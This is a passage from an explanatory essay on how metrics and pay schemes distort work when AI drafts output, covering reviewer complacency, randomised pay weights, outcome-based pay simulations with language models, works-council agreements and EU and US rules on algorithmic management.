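The reviewer stops studying the claims once the AI decides more than 70% of them, and accuracy then drops from about 92% to about 78%. It recovers as the AI takes over the remaining claims, but only to 90%. For accuracy alone, the firm would do best to have the reviewer decide every claim. Professional pride would make the drop smaller, because many reviewers would study the claims anyway. A rule requiring reviewers to explain their decisions would also help.

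The workplace evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, people approved more changes without comment as AI took over much of the reviewing, but their heavier workload could explain this just as well as lower motivation could. The abandoned pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* are similarly ambiguous, because a reviewer may ignore a change for lack of time or lack of interest in an agent's work.

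Evidence on skill is less direct. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall occurred mainly where AI replaced tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI supported people's judgement. This suggests that fewer people are getting the early practice that would make them good checkers, but it doesn't measure anyone's skill. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which trainees had to learn essential skills outside their official training.

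In the Argentine writing experiment, by contrast, people who had used AI explained the business problem no worse on average than those who had not. But the experiment covered only one task, and skill may take years to fade. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost routine work with simulated practice, like the mock trials that law students hold. They see a limit, because AI could probably take over any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

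People who check AI work also help to automate their own jobs. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction can become training data for the next model. Lawyers as a group might prefer to withhold their corrections, but any lawyer who refuses loses the fee to somebody else.

Checking is hard to measure. Checkers have a reason to approve work quickly if their employer counts approvals, and to invent faults if it counts the faults they find. METR paid its maintainers by the hour and added a bonus when their peers rated their reviews as high quality. That rewards care more directly, but it takes up the time of other experts, who are in short supply.

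## Better measures, worker participation and legal limits

The simplest remedy for a bad metric is to reward it less. When MedTech Corp halved its quota of AI queries, padding fell much more than work-related use did. Holmström and Milgrom's theory supports going further, since an employer who needs unmeasured work may have to keep rewards weak even on the tasks it measures well. But weaker rewards also reduce the useful effort they were producing. A firm whose piece rates work, like the one that installs car windscreens, would lose output by abandoning them. Employees with weaker bonuses also still care about promotion, so the employer may have to stop showing promotion panels the count as well.

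### Keeping workers unsure what will count

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know which questions an exam will contain have to study the whole syllabus. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when this argument holds for pay. In their model, an employer needs two tasks done in reasonable balance but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If the employer publishes a rate for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. They prove that published rates can't get both kinds of worker to do both tasks, even if the employer offers a choice of pay schemes.

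An employer can instead announce two pay schemes that favour different tasks and pick one at random, without telling the worker which until the work is done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst works ten hours and finds writing reports slightly easier than checking them. If both tasks earn 20 an hour, every split pays 200, so the analyst only writes. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether writing earns 30 and checking 10, or the reverse. Ten hours of writing then pays either 300 or 100, while five hours of each pays 200 for certain. The average is the same, so an analyst who dislikes risk will do a good deal of checking to make the pay more predictable.

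Hiding the weights usually leaves the worker with some risk, and the employer has to pay higher wages to make up for it. Hiding them is therefore worse than publishing them when balance between the tasks matters little, when the worker doesn't much mind risk, or when the employer already knows which task the worker prefers. The last condition matters for AI because, if everyone knows that an assistant has made writing much easier than checking, the employer can simply pay more for checking. Hiding the weights also works best when the worker only mildly prefers one task, and AI probably makes that preference strong by making text so easy to produce.

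Random weights only work if each task has a score, so they don't help when nobody can measure the checking. An employer could apply the same idea by having senior people read a few randomly chosen reports in full each quarter, though this would take some of their time.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools gamed a published ranking formula, for instance by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figures. This shows that known weights can do harm, but not that hiding them helps. The model also assumes that uncertainty harms workers only through financial risk, whereas BT's advisers resented managers who kept changing which statistics they watched. An employer can reduce that problem by explaining the lottery in advance, since only its result has to stay secret. Kala and Lyons's trial suggests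 that explanations matter.

### Giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people

Holmström and Milgrom proposed dividing jobs by how easily the employer can measure the tasks. One person does the measurable work for a strong bonus, and another does the rest for a fixed wage. The bonus then can't pull anyone away from unmeasured work, because the person who earns it has no unmeasured work to do. They found that this division can be worthwhile even when the two people have identical abilities.

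The earlier example of the analyst's day shows the gain from giving each analyst one task. In that example, t1 hours of writing and t2 of checking produce work worth 4√(t1·t2). Two analysts on fixed wages who each split eight hours evenly between the tasks produce work worth 4√(8·8) = 32. If one only writes, for a bonus of 2 an hour, and the other only checks, the writer works ten hours and the checker eight. Their work is then worth about 35.8, or 33.8 after subtracting the 2 that the longer day costs the writer, so the surplus rises by about 6%.

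A little field evidence fits this. In Manthei and Sliwka's bank study, the distortion did not appear in large branches, where staff specialised more.

Separating writing from checking causes more problems as AI makes writing easier. A writer on a bonus has no reason to make drafts easy to check, and can now send the checker far more of them, much as programmers overloaded reviewers at the company that doubled its pull requests. People who only write also learn less about why reports fail. Some work can't be split. For example, a lawyer exercises judgement while drafting a clause, so a second lawyer would have to repeat most of the thinking to check it.

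### Paying for verified results

Employers who reward token use could reward results instead. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how many tasks are completed per dollar of computing, counting only those that pass an independent check. Under this rule, which they call outcome-max, someone should keep an AI agent working only while extra spending solves more tasks per dollar than the average so far.

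The researchers tested the idea with simulated employees rather than real ones. One language model played an employee supervising a second model that did the work. They told some simulated employees to keep asking for more and others to get a correct result cheaply. The table shows the results for software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

| | Told to keep going | Told to finish cheaply |
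|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| All tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Easy tasks solved | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Hard tasks solved | 39.8% | 25.0% |

The frugal employees used less than half the tokens and solved about as many tasks overall, but did much worse on the hard ones. Two cases from the study show why. In the first, both agents' initial repairs were correct. The frugal employee accepted the repair after 7,696 tokens, while the persistent one used 33,602 on further tests and documentation. In the second, both initial repairs were wrong. The persistent employee asked whether existing code would still work, which exposed the fault, while the frugal one said the repair looked good and stopped.

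Part of the trouble is the ratio itself. Suppose an agent has solved 50 tasks for $100 and could solve five more for another $20. The average would fall from 0.50 tasks per dollar to 0.46, so under the rule the agent should stop. But if each solved task is worth even $10 to the firm, the extra $20 would produce $50 of value. A firm should compare the extra cost with the value of the extra work, because a rule based on the average will tend to stop work on difficult tasks too early.

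The simulation also doesn't show that paying people for outcomes would make them work more efficiently, because the models were mostly following instructions about when to stop. When the researchers stated only the goal, the gain in efficiency was small and could have been zero. Real employees might also look for ways to get poor work past the check.

Xu and colleagues add a pay scheme, OutcomeShare, to deal with that. Employees receive a share of the value of verified work and pay a fine if they approve something faulty. The fine multiplied by the chance of an audit should equal the damage. If a faulty report costs the firm $1,000 and auditors would catch one in ten, the fine has to be $10,000. In their simulation, the scheme cut faulty deliveries from 61.3 a week to 2.9, but it also cut correct ones from 38.3 to 19.4, because employees held back work they were unsure about. The simulation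 assumed that employees could judge fairly well whether each piece was right.

The scheme fails for work that nobody can verify. If auditors could recognise only one bad piece of advice in a hundred, the fine for $1,000 of damage would be $100,000, which few employees could pay. By the time legal advice proves wrong, the adviser may have left. If a firm paid extra only for verified results, employees would also shift effort towards verifiable tasks, which recreates the original problem. Fines could make people refuse difficult cases. According to research that Ederer and colleagues cite, some American hospitals avoided sick patients after the authorities published report cards on the hospitals. Outcome pay therefore suits calculations and bug fixes much better than advice, where a fixed wage and a manager who can overrule the scores are probably safer.

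### A say in goals and data

Employees often know better than their managers which outputs people use, so they could help choose better measures. Krzywdzinski and colleagues followed a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees as it introduced software to analyse manual work. Sensors, some worn by workers, recorded movements for two weeks at a time. The software recognised actions such as walking and lifting, and calculated walking distances, waiting times and the share of awkward movements.

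German law requires a works council, a body that employees elect, to approve technology that can monitor performance. After a trial at four sites, management and the works councils reached an agreement:

- Taking part was voluntary.
- The data were anonymous, and managers could not use them to judge individuals.
- Nobody measured workers during breaks.

The agreement barred the company from tracking people in real time, which the software could have done. Engineers also asked workers about faulty machines, waiting times and badly designed workstations before deciding what to measure. The agreement's terms remove most of workers' reason to game the figures, since nobody gains from a better figure that can't be traced to them.

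They did not remove distrust. Some workers who suspected surveillance left off the sensors or deliberately worked slowly, and some called themselves "lab rats". The explanations they received were technical and hard to follow. Workers who accepted the project did so mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders. Workers also had little part in the last stage, when engineers, data specialists and local managers interpreted the results, which helps to explain why the project still centralised knowledge. The researchers formally interviewed managers, engineers and data specialists but heard from workers only informally, on a two-day visit, so they may have missed some objections.

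The case applies only partly to offices. A warehouse worker can refuse to wear a sensor, but office software records activity whether or not anyone agrees, so office staff have less bargaining power unless the law gives them a right of approval. The ban on individual monitoring also worked because the company wanted to improve a process. An employer that wants scores for appraisals could not accept such a ban. But many useful questions about office work can be answered without names. A company could count how often anyone opens each type of report and drop the types that nobody reads, without learning who wrote them. Analysts could help interpret these figures, since they know which readers rely on an emailed summary instead of the report.

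Evidence on worker participation is favourable but thin. Anna Milanez of the OECD ran a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturers, described in *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*. Workers, managers and works council members discussed a simulated management system and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs, but the experiment did not test it in a working factory. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* is closer to office work because it surveyed finance as well as manufacturing, in seven countries. It found that workers did better where employers consulted them, though this may be because better employers consult more. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes the effect of worker representation on how firms use AI as largely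 unstudied.

The main drawback of worker participation is the time it takes. In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski accepts that consultation can slow the introduction of new systems but considers the delay worthwhile. Participation also depends on workers having some power. Cornell University employment relations researcher Doellgast and co-authors found that negotiations over AI achieve more where employers can't easily leave the arrangement and where institutions support collective representation.

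### What the law requires

Most rules on algorithmic management protect privacy, require employers to explain their systems or require a person to make the final decision, but few address whether a metric measures anything useful.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data an organisation in the EU uses | In force since 2018 |
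| AI Act, employment rules | People whom employers recruit or manage with AI | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who find work through apps and websites | National laws due on 2 December 2026, mostly late |
| Quality Jobs Act | Employees across the EU | Commission proposal due on 15 December 2026 |
| FAIR Act | Workers in New Jersey | Bill |

The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as dismissal. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that a manager's signature may not be enough to comply. In a 2023 case about a refused bank loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if staff have no real influence on the outcome. By the same reasoning, an employer may break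 the law if its managers just approve a software ranking of candidates for promotion. An Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of drivers' deactivations was symbolic. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined the company €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

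A manager who thinks carefully about how many reports an analyst filed before refusing a promotion would satisfy this rule, even if nobody had read the reports.

In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, partly because its software did not reliably measure working time. The software logged employees as inactive when they had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and the company could deduct that time from their pay if they did not justify it or make it up. The CNIL objected that employees might have been in a meeting or on the phone. Jessica Hornig's social workers had much the same complaint about UnitedHealth. The law defines working time, which gives regulators something to compare such logs with, but it does not define a useful report.

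The AI Act classes most AI systems that evaluate staff, allocate their tasks or influence promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Their providers, usually software companies, will have to manage risks, check data quality, make the systems accurate and allow people to oversee them. Employers will have to tell staff before using such a system. A system counts as accurate if it does what its provider designed it to do, so software that correctly counted reports nobody reads would presumably meet this requirement. The Act may not cover a simple counter, because it doesn't reach management tools outside its definition of AI (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*). The Act already bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

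The Platform Work Directive goes further, but it covers only platform workers, so a salaried insurance analyst gets nothing from it. It presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, consult their representatives before changing those systems, and leave suspensions and dismissals to a human. Workers can also contest significant decisions. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that 23 EU countries missed the deadline for writing these rules into national law, and Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

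The European Parliament called in late 2025 for similar rules covering all workers. It wanted people, not software, to decide on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline, and employers to explain how their systems affect working conditions. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it is preparing the Quality Jobs Act in response. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes leaked drafts that would also require governments to keep algorithmic management proportionate and to consult unions and employers about it. A draft reported in Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) would ban dismissal by algorithm and let unions request reviews of flawed systems. The Commission can still change the text before it adopts the proposal, and governments and the Parliament would then have to agree on it.

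Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to cover what data-protection rules do not, because a system can respect everyone's privacy and still set unreasonable targets. They would make employers assess the risks to health, equality and professional autonomy before introducing a system and for as long as they use it. They also want unions to bargain over how a system works, since a union that hears about it shortly before installation has no real influence.

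German works councils already have some of these rights. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that employers must inform the council about a planned AI system, including its purpose and its effects on staff, before they decide on it. The council can go to a labour court to enforce this. Together with the council's power over monitoring technology, this lets employees object that a count is pointless. Their objections are probably a better test of a metric than a judge could apply. Firms without a works council don't have this check.

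American workers have fewer protections, and most of the proposals come from the states. New Jersey's FAIR Act would stop employers from using AI on workers' devices to watch them outside working hours and would ban discrimination by AI, according to the campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ. The site also says that nearly a third of employed people in the state have to use AI at work. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have prevented employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss staff. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* covers the limits that unions have negotiated, but most American office workers don't belong to a union.

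Since 2022, large warehouse employers in California have had to tell workers their quotas, and they can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking their breaks. A similar limit on how demanding office targets can be might have reduced the time that MedTech Corp's staff spent producing 200 queries a month, but it would not have ensured that the queries were useful. Legislators have some reason not to regulate usefulness, since an employer that pays for useless work mostly wastes its own money. But analysts can lose promotions over a meaningless count, and their colleagues lose time reading the resulting work. The review that unions could request under the leaked draft of the Quality Jobs Act might offer these workers a remedy, if the final text treats a metric's failure to measure anything useful as a flaw.
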